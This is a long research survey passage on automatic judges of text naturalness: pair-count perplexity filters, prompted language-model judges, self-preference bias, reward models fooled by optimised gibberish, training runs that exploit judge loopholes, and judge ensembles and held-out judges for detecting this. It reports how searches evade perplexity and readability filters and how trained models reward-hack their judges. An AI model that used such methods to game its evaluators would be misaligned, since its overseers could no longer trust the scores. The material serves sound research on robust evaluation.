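The judge computes perplexity in windows of eight tokens, which contain seven pairs, and rejects a text if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276, or an average of about 10.6 nats per pair. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text in a validation set would pass. A window with one unseen pair at 13.8 nats and six pairs at 4 nats averages only 5.4, so it passes easily. This leniency is sensible because people often combine words in new ways.

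A judge that uses a table of pair counts can be checked by hand, unlike a neural judge. A researcher can see which pair caused a high score, look up its count, and find out whether the pair came mainly from a source such as Reddit or computer code. Scoring takes only a few table lookups, and the same table works for every target model.

Boreiko and colleagues found that the pair-based judge's perplexity correlated well with Llama 2 7B's on ordinary instructions. It was usually higher, as expected of a model that sees only one previous token. However, when they compared the two judges on other text, they left out text from searches that had minimised only the pair-based score. Searches adapted to the pair-based judge also produced text that passed it.

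The judge rejected only one of 300 English queries, or 0.3%, but it made many more errors on translations of the same queries:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean, Chinese | 0.0% |

Boreiko and colleagues relate the errors to word structure, since languages such as Finnish build long words from many parts. They also note that the text collection is officially English only. But Russian has complex word forms too, and the judge hardly ever rejected Russian text. The alphabet may explain the errors better, because every language with a high rejection rate in their test uses the Latin alphabet.

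In Finnish, for example, "on" means "is". A tokeniser may use the same token for the English and Finnish words, and nearly all of its occurrences in the collection will be English. If "on" occurs five billion times and a particular Finnish continuation follows it 5,000 times, the judge gives that continuation a probability of one in a million, or a surprisal of 13.8 nats. Tokens for Russian or Korean characters rarely occur in English, so English text does not distort their counts in this way. Boreiko and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would mean that adding English text could make the judge worse at Finnish.

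A lower threshold would catch more gibberish but reject more natural text, especially in these languages. It would still miss the mistake in "The key to the old wooden cabinets are missing", because each word is plausible after the one before it. When this judge rejects a text, a researcher can inspect the unusual combination that caused the rejection, but acceptance shows only that neighbouring tokens are not too unusual together.

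## Asking a language model whether a text reads naturally

A prompted judge is a language model that researchers ask, in words, whether a text reads naturally. It can catch grammatical errors that a table of word-pair counts misses, and it can assess the text as a whole. The question can also name the setting, such as a search query or a bedtime story, which brings the judgement closer to the definition of naturalness. But the judge is still a model that learned to predict text, so its answers may favour predictable text, as perplexity does.

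### From an answer to a graded score

The simplest prompt shows the judge a text and asks whether a person might have written it, yes or no. A bare answer gives a search little guidance, since nearly all of its early candidates would get a "No". But the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answer words show how close the decision was. For a question *q* and a text *t*, the graded score is

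$$s(t)=\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid q,t)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid q,t)+P(\text{No}\mid q,t)}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This calculation leaves out the remaining 0.2, which belongs to other openings, such as "The" or "Well". Interpreting 0.75 as the share of readers who would accept the text requires checking the scores against readers' answers.

Ratings work similarly. If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 4.1, although the most likely printed rating is 4. The average can therefore separate texts that would get the same printed rating.

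A judge can also choose between two texts. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, labelled two chatbot responses A and B and applied the same formula to the probabilities of those letters. They ran each comparison again with the responses swapped and averaged the scores, because judges tend to favour a particular position. If a response scores 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its average is 0.55, so most of its apparent lead in the first run came from its position.

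Their judges wrote an explanation before choosing. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues instead told the judge to output only "1" or "2". Writing an explanation lets the model work through a difficult text, but the final probabilities then depend on what it happened to write. Once it has written something like "Response A is clearer", it is almost certain to choose A, and the score no longer shows how close the decision was.

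### A repetitive text and an unusual one

One example text is "The library opens at nine", five times in a row. Another is "The farrier rasped the mule's hoof by lantern light", a well-formed sentence with several rare words. Suppose the library sentence averages 4 nats per token the first time and 0.5 in each later copy, and the farrier sentence averages 6. Suppose also that a prompted judge, asked whether a person might write each text in a story, gives the probabilities in the table.

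| | Library text | Farrier text |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 1.2 nats | 6 nats |
| Perplexity | 3.3 | 403 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Probability of "No" | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Graded score | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two methods rank the texts in opposite orders, even if the same model produces both scores. Repetition lowers the library text's perplexity, but the prompted score uses only the probabilities of the words that could follow the question and the text. Predictable tokens don't directly raise the prompted score, and a text full of rare words can still make "Yes" the likely answer.

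The wording of the question matters. A model could reasonably answer "Yes" to "Is this text readable?" for the library text, since anyone can read it. Even a suitable question can get a wrong answer. Bhalla and colleagues found that their judge rated a looping text as highly as a readable one.

### A readability question and a perplexity filter

In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether a language model's readability ratings could detect text that a search had optimised for low perplexity. They asked GPT-4o to rate how readable each text was from 0 to 5, and compared its ratings with perplexity under a chat version of Llama 2. They set a threshold for each measure so that it caught 80% of the optimised texts, then counted how many ordinary texts it also rejected.

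The table gives the range over three tests. In the second row, a similar readability question was part of the search.

| Search | Ordinary texts rejected by perplexity | Ordinary texts rejected by the readability question |
|---|---|---|
| Without a readability question | 13–100% | 0–5% |
| With a readability question | 17–100% | 20–63% |

In the first row, the readability question caught most of the optimised text and rejected few ordinary texts, whereas the perplexity filter rejected almost every ordinary text in two of the three tests. The ordinary texts in those two tests were instructions to a chatbot. In the third test they were documents from a search dataset, and the filter rejected only 13% of them. Chatbot instructions are often short, which tends to raise their perplexity, so the choice of comparison text may explain part of the filter's failure.

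The readability question became much less reliable once the search included a similar question, even though the search used Llama 3.1 8B, not GPT-4o, to answer it. The two models are evidently similar enough that text that passes with one often passes with the other. On the search dataset, the readability question now rejected 63% of ordinary documents and the perplexity filter only 17%, so perplexity had become the better filter.

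GPT-4o may have been right about some of these texts. A search that favours readability may produce text that really is more readable, and Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov report that the scores from the search agreed with human evaluators. If the texts were more readable, part of the change shows that the readability score worked as intended but could no longer be used to distinguish optimised text from ordinary text. Researchers would need human ratings of the texts GPT-4o accepted to measure how often it was wrong.

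### Preference for familiar text

A prompted judge adds little information beyond perplexity if its answers mostly reflect how predictable the text is. Wataoka and colleagues examined this using 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' responses to the same request. For each of six open models, they computed the perplexity of both responses given the request, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared how often the model and the human voters chose the same response.

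Four of the six models, all except dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, favoured the response with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. Several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. The comparison with human votes is important because a predictable response may also be better, in which case a good judge should prefer it.

The researchers wanted to explain self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own output. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred a plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own response, which first explained that a language model cannot see physical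 objects.

All the open models assigned lower perplexity to their own responses than to those of other models. When differences in perplexity were similar, most models favoured their own responses about as often as those of other models. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that self-preference is a preference for familiar text.

The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available. Another model, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own responses, yet slightly underrated them, so something else must have offset the effect in that model. The study compared existing responses, which differ in style and content as well as perplexity, so it cannot show that low perplexity itself caused the higher ratings.

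### How much perplexity explains

Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation on a different bias. They gave judges a multiple-choice question with one correct and one incorrect answer, often in different languages, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured English answers. If this were only a preference for familiar text, the difference in perplexity between the answers should account for it.

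Preference in M-Prometheus-14B, a judge model trained for many languages, was measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of "1" and "2". Its correlation with the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation).

Adding the answer's language to the statistical model explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The improvement was small for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. A prompted readability judge could therefore underrate good Yoruba text even after correcting for perplexity.

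The judge would normally phrase an answer differently from the dataset, which raises the perplexity of the dataset's version. To reduce this effect, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's style, but they could not check all the rewrites by hand. They acknowledge that the resulting noise could make the correlations understate the role of perplexity and overstate the role of language.

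A search that minimised perplexity alone could also raise the prompted judge's scores, even if the two were only moderately correlated, because it can push perplexity very low. If the judge's score were linearly related to log-perplexity with a correlation of −0.35, a text three standard deviations below average in log-perplexity would score about one standard deviation above average. Some of that increase might reflect more natural text, and the relation may not hold for very repetitive text.

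In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) examined yes/no verdicts on specific requirements, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether a program passes a given test. When an output failed a requirement, they measured how often a judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its average error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

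GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on a programming benchmark, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. A program could check every verdict, so the bias did not depend on a vague question. GPT-5's own failures may have been harder to spot, but the ratio remained well above 1 in most groups of similarly difficult outputs.

For nine models with available perplexities, Pombal and colleagues sorted all outputs into four equal groups by their perplexity under the judge. If familiarity explained self-preference completely, the ratio within a group should be close to 1. These are the results for the group with the lowest perplexity:

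| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |

The programming result is the best evidence of a cause other than perplexity. The medical effect is tiny, and the third benchmark shows no self-preference in this group. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. The grouping is also coarse, so a judge's own outputs could still have lower perplexity than the others in the same quarter, and that difference could explain part of the remaining bias.

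The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. On this benchmark, recognition therefore separated biased from unbiased verdicts more clearly than perplexity did, though a model may recognise its own work partly because that work is predictable.

These three studies had models judge the quality of a response, the correctness of an answer or whether a specific requirement was met, but not whether a text was natural. Still, they suggest that a prompted judge's scores are partly independent of perplexity and have biases of their own. If the same model rewrites and judges the candidates in a search, as GPT-4o easily could, its style may gain an advantage, whatever the cause.

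### High scores for gibberish

Reward models are also learned evaluators, but they give a response a single number instead of answering a question in words. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether meaningless text could score highly. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the only reward and not requiring the output to be ordinary language.

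They trained on 10,000 real user requests and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They ran two versions of the search against each of two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same requests.

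| Average score | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

With the Llama-based model, 97.6% of responses from the first search and all 800 from the second scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. With the Qwen-based model, 97.9% from the first search and 92.9% from the second did. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The search returned programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

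In many reward models, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. If that holds here, the average gap of 26.3 points between the second search and GPT-5 implies odds of about 260 billion to one in favour of the gibberish. The model's scores therefore showed no sign of uncertainty about this unusual input.

The reward models gave high scores to particular patterns that training found, not to gibberish in general. In the second search against the Llama-based model, random tokens scored −18.15 on average before training, and only about 1% of these responses beat GPT-5's answers. A researcher who tested the reward model on random strings would have seen low scores and might have concluded that it was safe to optimise against.

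Zhang, Huo and colleagues also cut the responses from the first search to different lengths. At 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. They attribute the jump to length. But cutting a text also removes its ending, so the last 256 tokens may contain something that the reward model scores highly at any length. Putting that ending after a shorter text would help distinguish the two explanations.

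A search fooled these models even though they did well on ordinary text, as in Golan and colleagues' experiment, and the same could happen to a naturalness judge. The scores aren't comparable, because a reward model's score has no fixed upper limit, while a prompted judge's graded score cannot exceed 1. More importantly, nobody asked these reward models whether the text was readable. A prompted judge might well have answered "No" to every string, but the study did not test this. A search for strings that such a judge would call readable would probably have found different ones.

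### Which weaknesses a search finds first

Prompted judges can also accept nonsense, at least when they check mathematical answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave judges a correct answer and a submitted one and asked whether they matched. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a single opening curly bracket as correct on 84.7% of 471 problems, even though the prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same instructions, never accepted the bracket. This weakness can evidently be specific to one model, and a warning in the prompt may not remove it.

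A model in training can exploit a judge's weakness only if it sometimes produces the kind of text the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In one run, the first kind made up 1.40% of the model's responses and was accepted 90% of the time, while the second made up 1.87% and was accepted 30% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the first kind should earn about 3.2 rewards per step and the second 1.4. The model exploited the first kind before the second, although it had produced the second more often.

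In the main experiment, training led to exploitation in 12 of 36 runs. The kind of answer with the highest product was the first one exploited in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on difficult problems, and the researchers had first taught the model to produce these kinds of answers because it almost never did so on its own. Random gibberish was one of the 14 kinds, but the study did not cover style or fluency.

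The same calculation could still help test a naturalness judge. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of repetitive texts and 5% of texts made of word fragments. If 1% of an optimiser's candidates are repetitive and 40% are made of fragments, the judge will accept four times as many fragment texts as repetitive ones, even though its acceptance rate for fragment texts is ten times lower. Researchers therefore need to test the judge on the kinds of text their own optimiser produces, and to repeat the test as those texts change during the search.

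## Ensembles of judges and held-out judges

Testing a judge on an optimiser's output shows where the judge fails, but it doesn't stop the optimiser from exploiting those failures. A judge ensemble makes this harder by combining the scores of several judges, so that if one overrates a text, the others can still lower its score. Researchers can also check the result with a held-out judge, which the optimiser never uses. Both methods rely on the judges making different mistakes, but recent measurements suggest that language models make many of the same ones.

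### Why several judges might help

Every judge accepts some unnatural text. If different judges accept different unnatural strings, a search that has to satisfy all of them can exploit only the unnatural strings that every judge accepts, and those should be rare. The argument therefore depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

Suppose that two judges each accept 1 odd string in 1,000, and a search tries 100,000 odd strings to find one that both accept. The first judge accepts about 100 of them. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it accepts 1 in 1,000 of those 100, or 0.1 strings on average, so about nine searches in ten find nothing. But if the second judge accepts 30% of the strings that the first accepted, about 30 pass both.

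A third judge probably removes fewer strings than the second did, because a string that has fooled two judges is likely to have a property that fools judges in general. If the third accepts 80% of the remaining 30 strings, 24 remain that the search could find.

How much the judges' errors overlap depends on the kind of fault. The antelope sentence that fooled GPT-2 had a very low probability under RoBERTa, so the two models together would have rejected it. But five models that can copy from earlier in a text would all miss repetition, because each would give a loop a low perplexity.

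Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, found that text optimised for low perplexity under one model could be nonsense to people, and that this happened much less often when they averaged over two or three models. They considered human evaluation too expensive to use in the search.

### Averages, worst scores and votes

An average can hide disagreement between judges. In this example, two judges give log-perplexities in nats, where lower is better, and a score below 6 counts as approval.

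| | Odd text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Judge 2 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Worst score | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Unanimous vote | Rejected | Accepted |

The odd text gets the better average because the first judge's extremely good score outweighs the second's poor one. An optimiser can lower this average by one nat by improving both scores by one nat or either score by two, so it will concentrate on whichever judge is easier to exploit. Under the worst-score rule, improving the first judge's score doesn't help until the second judge's score improves.

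Averaging the perplexities without taking logarithms gives about 550 for the odd text and 67 for the natural one. The exponential magnifies the poor score, so this rule behaves much more like taking the worst score. "Average perplexity" can therefore mean either of two rules that rank these texts in opposite orders.

A unanimous vote accepts exactly the texts whose worst score is within the limit, so it works like a strict threshold on that score.

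Stricter voting rules reject more natural text. If five judges each reject 1% of natural texts and their errors are independent, requiring a unanimous vote to accept a text rejects 4.9%. Independence helps protect against odd strings, but it also makes these false rejections add up. One unusual judge can make this much worse. The judge based on word-pair counts rejects most Finnish queries, so a unanimous vote that included it would too. A majority vote would overrule that judge, but would also accept text that fools only three of the five.

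Using the worst score makes sense only if the judges' scales are comparable. If one model's perplexities are usually higher than the others', the worst score will nearly always be that model's, and the other judges will have little effect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put scores on a common scale by subtracting one constant for each judge and dividing by another, both set on data that the search does not use. For perplexity, the constants could be each judge's mean and standard deviation on natural text.

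Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also tested a rule that penalises disagreement. If *k* judges give scores *s*ᵢ with the mean *s̄*, and higher scores are better, the combined score is

$$S=\bar s-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2$$

In the example, the scores are the negative log-perplexities. With λ = 0.5, the odd text gets −4 − 0.5 × 9 = −8.5, which is lower than its worst individual score of −7, while the natural text stays at −4.2. But the rule penalises disagreement regardless of which judge is right, so it would also lower the score of a good text on a subject that only one of the judges handles well.

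### Ensembles of reward models

The best-measured evidence on ensembles comes from reward models. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five small models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers could then optimise text against the ensemble and see whether the large model's scores also improved.

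When used to select the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final result over a single small model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's average score eventually made the responses worse, but selecting by its lowest score or with a penalty for disagreement did not.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The worst score and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

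The five models' scores also diverged more as training went on. With clean labels, their variance almost tripled when the optimiser used the average, as would be expected if the optimiser was exploiting whichever model overrated the text. Adding a fifth model to a group of four made little difference in most cases.

These results probably overstate how well real judges would perform. The small models learned from another language model's labels, and that same model judged whether the text had improved, so its mistakes about human preferences counted as correct.

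Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they selected different ones more than half the time.

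Using models with different initial training helped the ensemble select better summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a larger reward model. That model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when a single model made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble's members differed only in the later stage of training, and 90% when their initial training differed.

But reinforcement learning found responses that every member of the ensemble overrated. In the human-rated dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, they made up about half of the model's responses. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

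Eisenstein and colleagues think ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but poorly for text far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Repetitive loops and strings of word fragments are also far from the text that most fluency judges were trained on.

Researchers disagree about the best way to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score generally worked slightly worse than the alternatives, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum to the mean. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and none was clearly better than the average at finding correct answers. Their generator solved only 3% of the problems it attempted, so small differences would have been hard to detect. The rule probably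 matters most when individual judges make large errors that the others don't share, as with Coste and colleagues' noisy labels. If all the judges make the same error, their average, minimum and vote are all wrong.

A model can also learn to exploit an ensemble of prompted judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked four models, including the one in training, "Is the answer correct?" and used the average log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics improved at first. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The solutions became formulaic, and most of the judges approved them even when they were wrong.

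Showing the judge the correct answer for only 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. This suggests that a few reliable verdicts can help more than adding several unreliable judges. Reliable verdicts on naturalness would have to come from people, since they can't be looked up like the answers to maths problems.

### How far language models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; guessing would have produced 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

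*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion by comparing each of 130 models with equally capable models from other developers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the consequences for a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent judges is

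$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another dataset, the majority vote was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best single judge. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the accuracy figures are lower than they would be on clearer cases.

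*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

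On the same data, the average correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. According to the paper's summary, the mixed group had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but that was true on only one of the two datasets. On the other, the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

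For two judges with the same error rate, the correlation is close to the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats, as long as errors are rare. The measured values can therefore go into the earlier example, in which each judge accepts 1 odd string in 1,000:

| Error correlation | Odd strings out of 100,000 that pass both judges |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.1 |
| 0.07 (frontier and open-weight) | 7 |
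| 0.39 (nine judges from seven families) | 39 |
| 0.56 (three frontier models) | 56 |

The table is only an illustration, because its correlations come from other tasks, with much higher error rates. The small models were wrong far more often than the frontier ones, which limits how high the correlation between a small model and a frontier model could be. But the table suggests that adding a different kind of judge can remove far more odd strings than adding another strong judge of the same kind.

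An average correlation can also hide an important weakness. Hossain and colleagues describe cases in which a group of judges shares an additional error that the others don't, which makes the majority less reliable even though the average correlation may fall. In a fluency ensemble, this could happen if three of five judges used the same flawed tokeniser. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to choose how to combine votes. When they tried this on eight other datasets, it selected a plain majority vote every time.

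### Shared error under a growing search

Afrin and Shihab show mathematically why more judges can't remove a shared error. Suppose that each judge's score is the text's true quality plus an error *c* that all the judges share and an error *u* of its own. If these errors are independent, the average over *J* judges has the error variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

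Adding judges reduces only the second part. The judges' disagreement reflects only *u*, so they can agree perfectly about a text that they all badly overrate.

Researchers cannot find an error that all the judges share by studying the scores alone. If every judge overrates a text by two points, the scores are the same as if the text were two points better and the judges were right. Researchers need information from outside the ensemble to tell the two cases apart.

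The number of candidates matters too. If the errors have light tails and the average has an error variance of *v*, the search's best of *K* candidates is overrated by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average. Suppose that a single judge has an error variance of 1, and half of it is shared. The limits are then:

| Judges | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
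| Unlimited | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The upper limit on error is the same for an unlimited number of judges scoring a million candidates as for one judge scoring a thousand candidates. Actual errors may be smaller, but an ensemble that works well for a short search may not be enough for a long one.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that increasing a reward also improves true quality if the reward is close enough to the true one on text from the original model, and that averaging several reward models can bring it closer. But if the judges share an error, averaging them doesn't remove it.

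### How a held-out judge reveals exploitation

A held-out judge scores the optimiser's output at intervals, but its scores never guide the search. If the text is becoming more natural, scores from both the held-out judge and the judge guiding the search should improve. If the search is exploiting the judge that guides it, only that judge's scores should keep improving.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a test for reinforcement learning. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger model from another family grade the same responses. The warning sign is a growing difference between their scores, since a constant difference may only mean that one judge is stricter.

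In a fluency search, the two judges' log-perplexities might develop like this:

| Round | Judge used in the search | Held-out judge | Gap | Change in gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Between rounds 200 and 300, the first judge's score improves while the held-out judge's gets worse, which is good evidence of exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests subtracting the initial gap between the judges' scores, as in the last column, to separate the effect of optimisation from their original disagreement. This would hide any exploitation of the first judge already present in the starting text. The paper also advises reporting both scores, since the gap alone doesn't show whether quality rose or fell.

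The gap can also widen when nothing has gone badly wrong, because a held-out judge is less likely to overrate the text that the first judge's errors helped to select. In the earlier example where naturalness and the judge's error have equal variances, a held-out judge with errors of the same size would give the best of 1,000 texts these scores, in units above average:

| Correlation of the judges' errors | Judge used to select | Held-out judge | Gap | Real naturalness |
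|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 2.3 |

The last column never changes, but the gap shrinks as the judges' errors become more alike. A small gap can therefore mean either that the text is good or that the held-out judge has the same weaknesses as the other judges.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model selected the responses, others with the same initial training rated them much more favourably than reward models with different initial training did. They point out that an earlier experiment by other researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, but built both on language models with the same initial training data. The gap it found may therefore have been too small. A general-purpose model that had not been trained on the preference data also showed more over-optimisation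 than their large reward model, which was trained on it.

Sharing a criterion can also hide problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same list. The training judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

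With a stronger training judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together, and judges using the list preferred the trained model to the original. But strong judges that assessed the answers without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The panel had missed these faults because the list didn't cover them.

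Judges can also share a criterion, such as perplexity. If a search lowers perplexity under one model, a second model's perplexity can reveal quirks of the first, but it will probably miss repetition and other faults that generally lower perplexity. A prompted judge or a grammar classifier is more likely to detect these faults. A different method doesn't guarantee detection, though, since GPT-4o accepted many texts that a search had optimised using a smaller model's answers to a similar question.

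A held-out judge also loses its independence if researchers act on its scores. The selection is mild if they stop the search above at round 200 because the held-out score was best there, since they are choosing among only four results. If they use the same judge to choose among hundreds of settings, it becomes part of the optimiser, and they need another judge for the final check.

### When people have to read the text

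The final check can be more objective in tasks with a definite answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives each question a correct answer that is hidden from both the judge and the model in training. If the judge accepts more answers but no more of them are correct, it has been fooled more often. Naturalness has no answer key, because its definition refers to what a competent reader would accept. People therefore have to provide the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's argument requires.

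Human reading matters most when the automatic scores look best. If a text scores better than ordinary writing and every judge approves it, the text may be excellent or the judges may share an error, and the scores can't distinguish the two. People also need to read samples when researchers change the judge, the optimiser or the kind of text, because earlier checks may no longer apply.

The time readers need depends on whether they check every candidate or only the finished prompts. If a reader needs ten seconds per prompt, checking all 76,800 candidates in one run of Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar's search would take 213 hours, while reading 100 finished prompts would take about 17 minutes.

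Most of the texts given to readers should be chosen at random, to show how common a fault is. Adding the highest-scoring texts and those the judges disagree on most makes rare faults easier to find, but researchers should report those results separately. Mixing in unlabelled human-written texts gives a fair comparison. Readers should also see several outputs together, since a text that seems natural on its own may be identical to the next one.

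Reading outputs can also improve the automatic checks. Eisenstein and colleagues found their five exploits by examining outputs, because every model in the ensemble gave the exploits high scores. Once they knew what to look for, they could use simple programs to count lists, lengths and numbers throughout training. A researcher who notices a stock phrase in a few samples can likewise search for it in thousands more.

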